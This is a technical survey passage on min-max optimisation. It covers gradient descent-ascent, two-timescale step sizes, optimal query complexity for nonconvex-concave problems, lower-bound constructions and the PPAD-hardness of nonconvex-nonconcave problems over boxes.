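The duality gap on a bounded set is at most a constant times this. Optimistic GDA has the same 1/√T rate for η below 1/(2L). *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel, 2022) also proves this rate, with and without constraints.

On the penalty square with η = 1/2, the resulting bound on the gap is about 28/√T, which guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after nearly eight million steps. The run from (1, 0.5) reaches that gap in about 50. The worst case comes from weak interactions between the players. For f = s·xy with small s, the gap after T steps is roughly s·exp(−s²η²T/2) times the starting distance. This is small when s is very small or when s is large enough to make the exponential tiny. It is largest at s = 1/(η√T), where it is of order 1/(η√T), so no better power of T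 is possible for the last iterate. The averages of both methods converge at the faster rate 1/T.

Both methods are symmetric, meaning they combine past gradients in the same way for both players. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025) proves lower bounds for symmetric methods and shows that GDA with slingshot steps converges faster than those bounds allow. Slingshot steps don't carry over to general variational inequalities, a wider class of problems in which the variables need not divide into a minimising and a maximising group.

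### What "GDA does not converge" means

Shugart and Altschuler prove that simultaneous GDA fails on xy without constraints if its step sizes α for x and β for y fall into any of three categories:

- **Equal:** if α = β at every step, the distance from the centre never falls, even if the steps vary or are negative.
- **Non-negative:** as in the previous section, no step can shrink areas. Alternating GDA belongs here, because one of the two step sizes is always zero.
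- **Constant:** if α and β have the same sign, areas grow at every step. If they have opposite signs, distances along one direction grow by a factor of 1 + √|αβ| per step.

A convergent schedule must therefore vary over time, treat the players differently and sometimes step backwards.

Failure here means that no schedule fixed in advance works from every starting point, so non-negative steps can still succeed from a particular one. For example, from (1, 1), moving only x with α = 1.001 and then only y with β = 999 leads to (−0.001, 0.001). The same two steps take (1, 0.9) to about (0.1, 99.9).

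On the square [−1, 1]², equal steps fail from every starting point except the centre, for the reason given in the previous section. Unequal constant positive steps also fail there, although the next section shows that unequal steps help on problems that are nonconvex in x and concave in y.

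## Nonconvex-concave problems and unequal step sizes

On f = xy, simultaneous GDA does not converge to the saddle point with any constant positive step sizes, but unequal step sizes can keep x close to its best value, 0. Two-timescale GDA is simultaneous GDA in which the minimising player's step size α is much smaller than the maximising player's step size β. Because y moves quickly, it stays close to a best reply, so x roughly follows gradient descent on the worst-case value Φ(x) = maxᵧ f(x, y).

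The method requires f to be concave in y, so that gradient ascent can find the best y for each x, but f only needs to be smooth in x. Heusel and colleagues proposed the method for GANs in 2017 and proved that it converges near certain solutions. Lin and colleagues first bounded the number of steps in 2020, and their 2025 article gives simpler proofs. Their theorems allow any x and restrict y to a bounded convex set, such as a box.

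### A function that needs unequal steps

Let f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 0.4xy − 0.05y², with x and y unconstrained for simplicity. The best reply to x is y = 4x, which gives Φ(x) = 0.3x², so the minimising player should choose x = 0. But f is concave in x for fixed y, and for positive x the gradient step moves x towards zero only if y is above 2.5x. If y adjusts too slowly, x diverges.

One step of GDA multiplies areas in the plane by

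1 + α − 0.1β + 0.06αβ.

If β is at most 10α, this factor is above 1 and the iterates diverge from almost every starting point. With β = 1, GDA converges for every α below about 0.094. The condition number κ = L/μ is about 11.5 here. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis showing that, close to a solution, a ratio β/α of order κ is necessary and sufficient for convergence. *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses functions of the same form to show that GDA needs at least order κ/ε² steps on some strongly concave problems, whatever constant step sizes it uses.

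### The theorem for strongly concave problems

Suppose that f is smooth with constant L and strongly concave in y with constant μ, and that y lies in a convex set of diameter D. Lin and colleagues set

α = 1/(16(κ + 1)²L) and β = 1/L.

Let Δ be the amount by which Φ(x₀) exceeds the minimum of Φ. The theorem states that GDA finds an x with ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε in a number of steps of order

(κ²LΔ + κL²D²)/ε².

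The proof starts with the slope of Φ. Strong concavity gives each x a single best reply y\*(x), and Danskin's theorem states that

∇Φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*(x)).

The best reply changes with x, but this has no first-order effect on the value Φ, because no small change in y can raise f at first order from its maximum. The best reply moves at most κ = L/μ times as far as x, because a move in x changes the slope in y by at most L times the length of the move, and curvature of at least μ offsets that change within a distance of L/μ times that length. Φ is therefore smooth with constant 2κL.

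GDA evaluates the slope in x at yₜ and not at y\*(xₜ), so the proof has to control the tracking error δₜ = ‖y\*(xₜ) − yₜ‖². An ascent step with β = 1/L multiplies the squared distance to the current best reply by at most 1 − 1/κ. Then x moves and the best reply moves with it. Combining the two effects gives

δₜ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³L²α²) δₜ₋₁ + 4κ³α² ‖∇Φ(xₜ₋₁)‖².

With the chosen α, the bracket is at most 1 − 1/(4κ), so old errors fade and only recent movements of x matter.

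Smoothness of Φ gives the descent inequality. The slope that x follows differs from ∇Φ by at most L√δ, which leads to

Φ(xₜ) ≤ Φ(xₜ₋₁) − (7α/16) ‖∇Φ(xₜ₋₁)‖² + (9α/16) L²δₜ₋₁.

Adding up the recursion for δ shows that the total tracking error is at most 4κD² + 16κ⁴α² Σ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖². With the chosen α, the part of this that depends on the slopes undoes only about 8 per cent of the guaranteed descent. Since Φ can fall by at most Δ in total, the average of ‖∇Φ‖² over T visited points is at most

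(160κ²LΔ + 6κL²D²)/T,

and setting this equal to ε² gives the theorem.

A rough estimate explains why the step ratio contains κ². If x moves a distance s per step, the best reply moves up to κs. Since y closes only about 1/(2κ) of its distance to the best reply per step, it can trail by about 2κ²s. The resulting error in the slope, 2κ²Ls, is small compared with the slope s/α only if α is well below 1/(κ²L). This estimate is for the worst case. The function in the previous example needs a ratio of about 11, whereas the theorem's formula gives about 2,500.

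Gradient noise adds to the tracking error. If each step averages M gradient samples with expected squared error σ², every ascent step adds up to σ²/(L²M) to the expected δ. The recursion removes about 1/(4κ) of δ per step, so the noise can build up to 4κσ²/(L²M) in δ and contribute up to 4κσ²/M to the squared error in x's slope. Lin and colleagues therefore use a batch size M of order κσ²/ε², for a total of order κ³/ε⁴ samples. With a single sample per step, their proof gives a total of order κ³/ε⁵ samples.

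Both counts apply to an x chosen at random from the iterates, and there is no guarantee for the last iterate or for the pair (x, y). Lin and colleagues remark that practitioners usually return a point where the learning curve has stopped changing.

### What breaks when the value function has kinks

If f is concave in y but not strongly concave, the best reply can jump. For f(x, y) = xy with y in [−1, 1], it jumps from −1 to 1 as x increases through zero. The distance from y to the best reply can then be 2 however small α is, and the recursion for δ gives no bound because κ is infinite. Φ also has a kink at x = 0, so the target becomes ε-optimization-stationarity, which is defined by the gradient of the Moreau envelope.

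The value of f still changes slowly. Lin and colleagues assume that the slope of f in x has length at most G, which means that Φ changes by at most G times the distance x moves. They track the gap

gₜ = Φ(xₜ) − f(xₜ, yₜ),

which is what the maximising player could gain by switching to a best reply.

A small gap is enough to make x move in a useful direction. Let x̂ be the minimiser in the definition of the envelope and s the distance from x to x̂. Smoothness of f in x, together with Φ(x̂) + Ls² ≤ Φ(x), gives

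∇ₓf(x, y)·(x̂ − x) ≤ g − Ls²/2.

A small step against the gradient therefore brings x closer to x̂ whenever g is below Ls²/2. The envelope's gradient has length 2Ls, so this threshold is that length squared, divided by 8L. Reaching tolerance ε requires an average gap of order ε²/L.

To bound the average gap, the proof cuts the run into blocks of B steps and compares y with a fixed target, the best reply at the start of the block. Gradient ascent towards a fixed target loses at most LD²/2 in total, because the loss at each step is at most L/2 times the drop in the squared distance. Meanwhile x moves at most αG per step, so the target stays nearly optimal, at an extra cost of about αG²B per step. Apart from a starting term that fades, the average gap is therefore at most about

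αG²B + LD²/(2B).

The best B makes this of order GD√(αL). For this to be of order ε²/L, α has to be of order ε⁴. The theorem uses

α = min{ ε²/(80LG²), ε⁴/(4096L³G²D²) } and β = 1/L.

For small ε, the number of steps is of order L³G²D²Δ/ε⁶. A step lowers the envelope by order αε², so the step size α contributes a factor of 1/ε⁴ and the squared slope contributes 1/ε².

Subtracting μ‖y − y₀‖²/2 from f, for some allowed y₀, makes f strongly concave in y and leads to the same power of ε. The subtraction lowers Φ by at most μD²/2, which changes the envelope's gradient by order D√(Lμ), so μ has to be of order ε²/(LD²). Then κ is of order L²D²/ε², and the κ²/ε² in the strongly concave theorem grows as 1/ε⁶.

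With noisy gradients and one sample per step, Lin and colleagues let α shrink like ε⁶ and β like ε². The count rises to order 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 256. They also treat functions that themselves have kinks in x, such as neural networks with piecewise linear units. For these functions, the counts with exact gradients rise to about 1/ε⁶ for strongly concave problems and 1/ε⁸ for concave problems.

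### How small the step ratio must be on xy

Lin and colleagues give xy, with x free and y in [−1, 1], as an example of a problem that meets their conditions. Its constants are L = 1, G = 1 and D = 2. As before, ε-optimization-stationarity means |x| ≤ ε/2.

Without clipping, the quantity βx² + αy² grows by a factor of only 1 + αβ per step, as before, and a clip lowers it, so with small steps the iterates nearly follow an ellipse. They leave the wall y = 1 just after x passes zero, where the quantity is about α. A quarter of a turn later y is near zero, so βx² is about α and

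|x| ≈ √(α/β).

Starting from (1, 1) with β = 1, x first falls by α per step while y stays at 1. Then the orbit begins.

| α | Steps until x reaches 0 | Largest \|x\| afterwards | Largest slope of the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Every point on the orbit is ε-optimization-stationary only if √(α/β) is at most about ε/2, so the step ratio α/β must be at most about ε²/4, or 0.0025 for ε = 0.1. The second row slightly exceeds the limit of 0.05 because finite steps push the iterates a little outside the ellipse.

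The theorem only bounds the average squared slope of the envelope, which is a weaker requirement. Along the orbit x oscillates sinusoidally, so the average of (2x)² is 2α/β, and a ratio α/β of ε²/2 is enough to bring it down to ε². The slope is even smaller at the best visited point, because x passes through zero twice in every turn.

For ε = 0.1 the theorem's step size is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, 400,000 times smaller than 0.0025. From x = 1, the first phase would take 160 million steps instead of 400. Lin and colleagues used far larger steps in their experiments, with ratios β/α of 10, 100 and 1,000. In one task, robust logistic regression on six datasets, the maximising player puts extra weight on the training examples that the classifier handles worst. Two-timescale GDA converged faster on this task than a method that nearly solves the maximisation before each step in x.

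While x stays near zero, y keeps swinging between −1 and 1, so the pairs (x, y) never approach the saddle point, and the theorem doesn't contradict the failure of GDA on xy. For convex-concave problems, Lin and colleagues suggest two runs, one with small steps for x and the other with small steps for y. For xy on the square [−1, 1]², with a step-size ratio of 10,000 in each run, the x from the first run and the y from the second are both within about 0.01 of zero, so their duality gap is at most about 0.02.

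### When x also lies in a box

Confining x to a box guarantees two of the assumptions, that slopes are bounded and that Φ has a minimum. The proof for concave problems also still works. The point x̂ now lies in the box, so clipping cannot move x farther from x̂, and clipping never lengthens a step. The rest of the proof doesn't depend on how x moves, so the 1/ε⁶ bound also holds for projected simultaneous GDA.

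Boţ and Böhm (2022), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, cover this case directly, allowing x to lie in any closed convex set. They obtain a complexity of order 1/ε⁶ with exact gradients and 1/ε⁸ with noisy ones, though they update x and y alternately rather than simultaneously. Their step size for x is again of order ε⁴ when the gradients are exact.

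The envelope accounts for the box constraints as long as its minimisation over w is restricted to the box. *Efficient Search of First-Order Nash Equilibria in Nonconvex-Concave Smooth Min-Max Problems* (2020) extends the usual interpretation of a small envelope gradient to this constrained setting.

For the objective xy, the effect of the box constraints depends on the interval allowed for x. If x lies in [−1, 1] and α is well below β, the orbit fits inside the box and the constraints have no effect. If x lies in [0, 1], GDA reaches an exact saddle point after finitely many steps. Since x is never negative, y never decreases. Once y is positive, x falls by at least a fixed amount per step until it reaches 0, where both variables stop changing. Every pair (0, y) with y ≥ 0 is a saddle point of this restricted problem.

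### Where the slow rates come from

Mahdavinia and colleagues show that both theorems are tight for their own step sizes: some functions really do need order κ²/ε² or 1/ε⁶ steps. A long, gentle slope shows why. Suppose that f depends only on x and falls by Δ in total along a stretch with slope 2ε. The stretch has length Δ/(2ε), and GDA covers 2αε per step, so it needs

Δ/(4αε²)

steps to cross. Inserting the theorem's values of α gives order κ²/ε² in the strongly concave case and 1/ε⁶ in the concave case.

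Gradient descent-ascent would cross the slope sooner with a larger α, but xy limits how large α can be. With β = L = 1, a tolerance of ε on xy requires α ≤ ε²/2, and crossing the slope then takes at least Δ/(2ε⁴) steps. No fixed α can therefore guarantee fewer than order 1/ε⁴ steps on both functions.

Extragradient and optimistic GDA do not improve the order of these rates. Mahdavinia and colleagues prove that both methods take order κ²/ε² steps in the strongly concave case and 1/ε⁶ in the concave case, with step ratios of the same order as for GDA. They also prove matching lower bounds for those step sizes. The corrected steps do remove a term that depends on how far y₀ is from a best reply to x₀.

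For strongly concave problems, their lower bound of order κ/ε² for GDA with arbitrary constant step sizes is a factor of κ smaller than the theorem's upper bound. A 2026 result closes this gap for a wider class of functions.

### Step ratios that are too small or too large

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker than strong concavity. It requires that

½‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x, y)) for all x and y.

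Under this condition, any point where the gradient of f in y is zero is a global maximum in y, and f is steep in y wherever it is far below its maximum. The function −y² − 3 sin² y satisfies the condition, although it is not concave. Gradient ascent in y still finds a best reply, so two-timescale GDA still makes sense.

The PL condition does not guarantee that GDA converges when both variables move at equal speeds. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a smooth function on [−1, 1]² that satisfies the PL condition in y and the corresponding condition in x. Continuous-time GDA converges to the saddle point if it starts close enough, but it circles forever from a region of other starting points. A variant of this counterexample is strongly convex in x.

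*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) extends this to discrete steps and unequal step sizes. If ρ = β/α is below a certain constant times κ², then for every schedule of non-increasing steps there is a function on which ‖∇Φ(x)‖² stays above a constant times LΔ at every visited point, even with exact gradients. The value function in this example is a convex quadratic in two variables.

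The construction begins with equal step sizes and the function √2 u·a, where the minimising player controls u and the maximising player controls a, each with two coordinates. Continuous-time GDA moves in circles on this function, as it does on xy, but the function's maximum over a is infinite. Subtracting ‖a‖² makes the value function ‖u‖²/2 but also damps the rotation. Ha then gives the maximising player two more variables, b, and subtracts ½‖R(a, b)‖². For every a, some b makes R(a, b) zero, so the value function is unchanged. Ha chooses R so that its slopes cancel the damping along one circle, which also attracts nearby paths.

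Stretching the maximising player's variables by √ρ relative to the minimising player's turns this cycle into one for step sizes with ratio ρ. It also lowers the PL constant to order L/√ρ, which gives a condition number of order √ρ. The example therefore fits a class with condition number κ as long as ρ is at most of order κ². The cycle is bounded, so it persists when the variables are constrained to a large enough box around it.

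A ratio far above κ² makes GDA slow but does not stop it from converging. For such ratios, Ha proves that the number of steps is at least of order

ρLΔ/ε² + κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴.

The first term comes from a long gentle slope like the one above. Ascent in y becomes unstable if β is above order 1/L, which limits α to order 1/(ρL).

The second term comes from noise. A random error in y's gradient pushes y off its best reply, which then displaces x. If time is measured by the sum of the steps β, the displacement of x forms in a time of order κ/L but disappears only over a time of order ρ/(κL), which is ρ/κ² times as long. A larger ratio ρ makes the displacement smaller but longer-lasting, and raising ρ beyond order κ² does not reduce the overall effect of noise.

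The best fixed ratio is therefore of order κ², which gives a complexity of order κ²LΔ/ε² + κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴ and matches the known upper bounds. For κ = 100, the step for y is 10,000 times as large as the step for x, up to a constant factor. The κ³/ε⁴ bound of Lin and colleagues doesn't contradict the κ⁴ in the noise term, because they assume strong concavity.

Ha's theorem covers simultaneous and alternating updates, but only with a fixed step-size ratio and steps that never increase. It does not rule out schedules whose steps grow or turn negative, like the slingshot steps of Shugart and Altschuler. Ha leaves functions that are merely concave in y to future work.

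## The best possible rates for nonconvex-concave problems

Two-timescale GDA needs up to order 1/ε⁶ steps to find an ε-optimization-stationary point of a nonconvex-concave problem. In autumn 2026 Pan and colleagues settled how much better any method can do with exact gradients. With D still the diameter of Y and Δ the initial excess of Φ over its minimum, the number of queries that is both necessary and sufficient for small ε is of order

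L²DΔ/ε³ for optimization stationarity, and

L^{3/2}D^{1/2}Δ/ε^{5/2} for game stationarity.

The table sets these counts beside GDA, leaving out constants and taking L = D = Δ = 1.

| Target and method | Order of the count | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization stationarity, two-timescale GDA | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
| Optimization stationarity, best possible | 1/ε³ | 10⁶ |
| Game stationarity, best possible | 1/ε^{5/2} | 10⁵ |

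The figure for GDA is an upper bound, and a matching lower bound is known only for the step sizes in the theorem. The examples in the previous section show that GDA with other fixed step sizes can need at least order 1/ε⁴ steps, or 10⁸ here, so a better step size might still narrow the gap.

Methods from 2019 to 2021 came within a factor of log²(1/ε) of the two optimal counts. The 2026 results remove this factor and prove that no further improvement is possible.

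If y has a million variables, each between 0 and 1, D is 1,000. This multiplies the count for optimization stationarity by 1,000, the count for game stationarity by about 32, and the bound for GDA, which contains D², by a million.

Game stationarity can take more queries to reach than optimization stationarity. If x₀ minimises Φ, then Δ = 0 and x₀ is optimization-stationary, so no queries are needed. A game-stationary pair also needs a suitable y, and Pan and colleagues prove that finding one can still take order LD/ε queries.

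### A chain that reveals one coordinate per query

Lower-bound proofs use functions that release information slowly. A simple one, with a single player, is

f(z) = ½(z₁ − 1)² + ½(z₂ − z₁)² + ½(z₃ − z₂)² + … + ½(z_T − z_{T−1})².

At z = 0, only the slope in z₁ is nonzero. Moving z₁ makes the slope in z₂ nonzero, moving z₂ does the same for z₃, and so on. GDA and extragradient are zero-respecting, meaning that they change only coordinates in which an earlier query returned a nonzero slope. Each query can reveal at most one new coordinate to such a method, so z_T stays at zero until the method has made T queries.

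This would prove a lower bound of T queries if the gradient had norm greater than ε at every point with z_T = 0. The quadratic chain doesn't satisfy this condition, because its gradient has norm only 1/T when z falls evenly from 1 to 0 along the chain.

*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) avoids this with a nonconvex chain. Wherever the slopes are small, every main coordinate must be either close to zero or above a threshold near one, and the first coordinate must be above the threshold. If the last coordinate is still zero, some high coordinate must be followed by a low one, and the function is steep wherever this happens. Moving one coordinate from low to high lowers the function by order ε²/L, so a total drop of Δ allows about LΔ/ε² stages. This alone gives the known bound of order 1/ε² for minimisation.

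The maximising player adds a delay between stages. Wu and colleagues connect two variables a and b of the minimising player through N coordinates of y. Apart from scaling, each connection is

h = −y₁²/(2N) − ½ Σ (y_k − y_{k+1})² + (a y₁ − ½b y_N)/√N − (N − 1)b²/(8N).

The slope in y₁ depends on a, the slope in each later y_k depends on its neighbours, and b is coupled only to y_N. A method must therefore update all N coordinates of y in turn before a can affect b. But the maximum of h over y is ½(a − b/2)² for every N, so increasing N adds queries without changing Φ.

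The size of Y limits the delay. The best y has length up to order N times the size of a and b, which are of order ε/L. It fits into a set of diameter D only if N is at most of order LD/ε. Multiplying the number of stages by the length of each connection gives

(LΔ/ε²) × (LD/ε) = L²DΔ/ε³.

For ε = 0.01 and L = D = Δ = 1, the hard function has about 10,000 stages with 100 coordinates of y in each, or around a million variables in total. The bound therefore implies little about problems with only a few variables.

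For game stationarity, the gradient condition has to fail at every pair (x, y), including pairs where y is on the boundary. Pan and colleagues therefore use a different construction, in which the players' coordinates alternate. Its connections have length of order √(LD/ε), about 10 in the same example, which gives 10⁵ queries.

### Methods that guess, and boxes

A method that isn't zero-respecting could make progress too early by moving coordinates whose slopes are still zero. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues add extra variables and, for each deterministic method, rotate the axes so that the points it tries never uncover the next coordinate early. Their lower bounds therefore hold for every deterministic method that uses only function values and gradients. The argument doesn't cover randomized methods, because choosing the rotation requires knowing which points the method will try.

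The rotation also needs a round set, because rotating a box generally changes it. Y is a ball in the construction for optimization stationarity. The example of Wu and colleagues also uses a ball, but the best y always lies inside it, and replacing the ball with the surrounding cube of side D leaves Φ and the order of the chain unchanged. The 1/ε³ bound for zero-respecting methods therefore also holds when y lies in a box with fixed sides, provided that the number of variables can grow, although some of the x variables still lie in a ball.

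### Perturbation and smoothing

Two changes to f account for most of the improvement over GDA. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Meets Perturbation*, separate their effects.

As in the previous section, perturbation subtracts a small quadratic penalty, here rᵧ‖y‖²/2, to make f strongly concave in y. The condition number κ is then about L/rᵧ. For f = xy with y in [−1, 1], the best reply becomes x/rᵧ, clipped to the interval, so it no longer jumps at x = 0. Near zero, Φ changes from |x| to x²/(2rᵧ).

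The penalty must be small enough to keep the answer accurate, and how small depends on the kind of stationarity. The penalty changes the gradient in y by at most rᵧD, so rᵧ can be of order ε/D for game stationarity. Optimization stationarity needs the smaller order ε²/(LD²) from the previous section. For ε = 0.01 and L = D = 1, κ is about 100 for game stationarity and 10,000 for optimization stationarity.

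Smoothing adds rₓ‖x − z‖²/2 to f, where z slowly follows x. When rₓ > L, the new function is strongly convex in x, which damps the rotation between x and y. If z were fixed, x would converge to the point x̂ that defines the Moreau envelope at z. Moving z slightly towards x is therefore roughly a gradient step on the envelope, which is differentiable.

Li and colleagues combine the two in Perturbed Smoothed GDA. One full update is

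x′ = P( x − α[∇ₓf(x, y) + rₓ(x − z)] )

y′ = P( y + β[∇ᵧf(x′, y) − rᵧy] )

z′ = z + θ(x′ − z).

For example, take f = xy with y in [−1, 1], rₓ = 4, rᵧ = 0.1, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. From x = 1, y = 0.5 and z = 1, the update gives x′ = 0.9, y′ = 0.585 and z′ = 0.995. Later iterates spiral into the saddle point, and in the long run their distance from it shrinks by about 1.7 per cent per step. Plain GDA with the same α and β keeps circling. (These step sizes are larger than the theorem allows.)

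The step sizes α and β can stay of order 1/L however small ε is, whereas in the GDA theorem α shrinks like ε⁴. Only z has to move slowly, with θ of order rᵧ/L.

The rates of all these methods follow from the number of steps they need on strongly concave problems, with κ set to order 1/ε for game stationarity and 1/ε² for optimization stationarity:

| Method | Strongly concave | Game stationarity | Optimization stationarity |
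|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed GDA | κ²/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Perturbed Smoothed GDA | κ/ε² | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Best possible | √κ/ε² | 1/ε^{5/2} | 1/ε³ |

Perturbation alone thus does nothing for the rate of optimization stationarity. Smoothing alone gives order 1/ε⁴ for both.

Li and colleagues also prove that the rates in the first two rows are tight for the step sizes in their theorems. Their examples for Perturbed GDA start so close to a solution that Δ is of order ε², but the long, gentle slope from the previous section gives the same rates for a fixed Δ. There, θ/rₓ replaces α, so z takes about rₓΔ/(4θε²) steps to cross the slope. This is of order 1/ε³ when θ is of order ε, and of order 1/ε⁴ when θ is of order ε².

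### From κ to √κ

The remaining improvement comes from acceleration. For a fixed z, the perturbed and smoothed problem is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, and the accelerated method FOAM reduces the error by a constant factor in order √(L/rᵧ) queries. Li and colleagues run FOAM as an inner loop before each move of z. They solve each inner problem to an accuracy that depends on ε, so a factor of log(1/ε) remains.

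Pan and colleagues remove the logarithm with Tracked-FOAM. It carries the inner solver's whole state over from one z to the next, so each inner run only has to reduce the error by a fixed factor of 400. The method also has a stopping test that the user can compute.

An inner loop isn't necessary. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, reach both optimal rates with MC-EGM, a single-loop method, meaning that it moves every variable after a fixed number of gradient evaluations. Each step consists of

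- a trial move of x and y from the current pair, as in extragradient,
- a corrected move that uses the gradients at the trial point,
- an update of a momentum term for y, which is the variable with the weaker curvature, and
- a move of z towards the new x, by a fraction of order √(rᵧ/L) instead of rᵧ/L.

At the boundary of the box, the gradient in y may never vanish, and ordinary momentum would keep building up toward the boundary. Before updating the momentum, MC-EGM subtracts the part of the gradient that the projection cancels. Each step after the first needs two new gradients.

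All the smoothing and perturbation methods in this section allow constraints on both players. Perturbed GDA, Smoothed GDA, Perturbed Smoothed GDA and MC-EGM are single-loop, while Tracked-FOAM and its predecessor have an inner loop. For game stationarity, MC-EGM returns the visited pair with the best computed score. For optimization stationarity, it returns a randomly chosen z, and the guarantee bounds the expected squared gradient norm of the envelope.

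Both optimal methods set their parameters using L, D and a bound on Δ, which users often don't know. *Efficient Parameter-Free First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Composite Minimax Optimization* (Ke, Mei and Zhang, 2026) gives a method with an inner solver that reaches order 1/ε^{5/2} without requiring any of these constants.

The constants are large. With L = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, MC-EGM's formulas give about 7 × 10¹⁰ steps for game stationarity and 1.2 × 10¹² for optimization stationarity, plus a short warm-up. If the slope bound G is also 1, GDA with the step size from its theorem would need about 10¹⁵ steps just to cross the gentle slope. The optimal method still needs several hundred times fewer steps, but its guarantee requires far more than a million queries.

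### Noisy gradients

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/ε⁶ for optimization stationarity when the gradients are noisy, for zero-respecting methods. The proof makes most of the y coordinates in the chain hard to discover by randomizing their gradients. When the next coordinate has a small slope s, the noisy gradient there is s/p with probability p and zero otherwise. This estimate is unbiased and has variance about s²/p, so a noise limit of σ² allows p to be as small as s²/σ².

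Wu and colleagues cap the terms that link neighbouring coordinates in the connections between stages, which keeps s at order ε^{3/2}. With ε = 0.01 and the other constants set to 1, s is about 0.001 and p about one in a million. Uncovering each of the million coordinates then takes about a million queries, for a total of about 10¹².

A single-loop method can match this rate. The stochastic method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues is nearly the same as MC-EGM in structure, but it estimates each gradient from a fresh batch of samples and allows constraints on both players. It needs order 1/ε⁶ samples for optimization stationarity, compared with a guarantee of order 1/ε⁸ for stochastic GDA. For game stationarity it needs order 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^{9/2} in a variant that assumes the gradients of individual samples are also smooth on average. The lower bound of Wu and colleagues does not cover game stationarity,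 so it does not settle whether these last two rates are the best possible.

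## Why nonconvex-nonconcave problems over a box are hard

When f is concave in y, the best methods find an ε-game-stationary pair with on the order of 1/ε^{5/2} queries. Without concavity, such a pair still exists on every box, but the number of queries any method needs to find one for the worst smooth f can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Theorists have known this for coupled constraints since 2020 but did not prove it for boxes until 2026, in a series of papers from February to October.

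### Minimisation has a potential

Nonconvexity alone does not explain the difficulty. As noted earlier, a projected step of size 1/L that covers a distance s improves a player's objective by at least Ls²/2. If a single player minimises a smooth f with values between 0 and 1, at most 2/(Ls²) steps can cover a distance of s or more. With L = 1, gradient descent must take a step shorter than 0.01 within about 20,000 steps, even if f is nonconvex and regardless of the number of variables. The value of f acts as a potential, a quantity that falls at every step and is bounded below.

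With two players, this potential disappears. Daskalakis and colleagues explain the difference by looking at paths on which every move benefits the player who makes it. Such a path can loop back to its start, which is impossible in minimisation. In the penalty game, where f = xy, suppose the players start at (1, 1). The keeper switches to x = −1, the kicker replies with y = −1, the keeper switches back to x = 1, and the kicker returns to y = 1. Each move helps the player who makes it, since f goes from 1 to −1 to 1 to −1 to 1, and the players end where they started.

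The missing potential also makes it easier to build hard functions. A natural design places the only solution at the end of a long, winding path. If f must fall along the path with a slope of at least g and its values stay between 0 and 1, the path cannot be longer than 1/g. If x-moves lower f and y-moves raise it, a path of any length fits into the same range. The box also has room for a long path, since a hypercube with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ corners.

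### PPAD and CLS

NP-hardness, the best-known evidence of difficulty, usually concerns problems that may have no solution. Here a solution always exists, so theorists use other complexity classes, built around simple problems that always have a solution.

The class PPAD is defined through a problem called End-of-a-Line. The problem concerns a graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each named by a string of n bits. Two short programs take the name of a vertex and return the next vertex and the previous one. Each vertex has at most one successor and one predecessor, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The all-zero vertex has a successor but no predecessor. Its line cannot run back into a vertex it has already passed, because that vertex would then have one predecessor too many, so the line must stop somewhere. The task is to find any end of a line other than the all-zero vertex.

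Following the line always works, but for n = 100 it may take about 10³⁰ steps, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every pair of programs. PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994, is the class of search problems that can be translated quickly into End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game and finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map are both PPAD-complete. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that finding an approximate fixed point of projected GDA is in PPAD.

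Some problems in PPAD also have a potential. In End-of-Potential-Line, a third program gives each vertex a number that rises with every step along a line. The class CLS, short for continuous local search, consists of the problems that a fast translation can turn into this puzzle. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS, a class of local-search problems. They also showed that finding a fixed point of gradient descent is CLS-complete. This is consistent with the count of 20,000 steps, because the hardness appears only when the tolerance is exponentially small. The potential makes minimisation easy at moderate accuracy, and the question is whether min-max problems are hard at that accuracy too.

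### Coupled constraints came first

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate fixed point of projected GDA is PPAD-complete when coupled constraints form a polytope inside the hypercube [0, 1]^d, even if L, 1/ε and the steepest slope of f grow only polynomially with d. They also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a method that learns about f only through queries needs a number of queries exponential in d in the same regime.

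Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, describe the objective behind the proofs for coupled constraints. Let M be a map from the hypercube to itself whose fixed points are hard to find, let F(x) = x − M(x), and take

f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y),

with a constraint that keeps every coordinate of x very close to the same coordinate of y. The slope in y is −F(x). The slope in x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which the constraint makes negligible. The minimising player therefore steps by −F(x), and so does the maximising player. Both move towards M(x), so they can rest only near a fixed point of M. The coupling cannot stop them elsewhere. If both players want to lower a coordinate, for example, it can block only the one whose coordinate is already lower.

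This f is linear, and so concave, in y. On a box, the methods of the previous section would therefore solve it in polynomially many queries. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* points out that the coupling was essential to the 2020 hardness result. The case of a box remained open.

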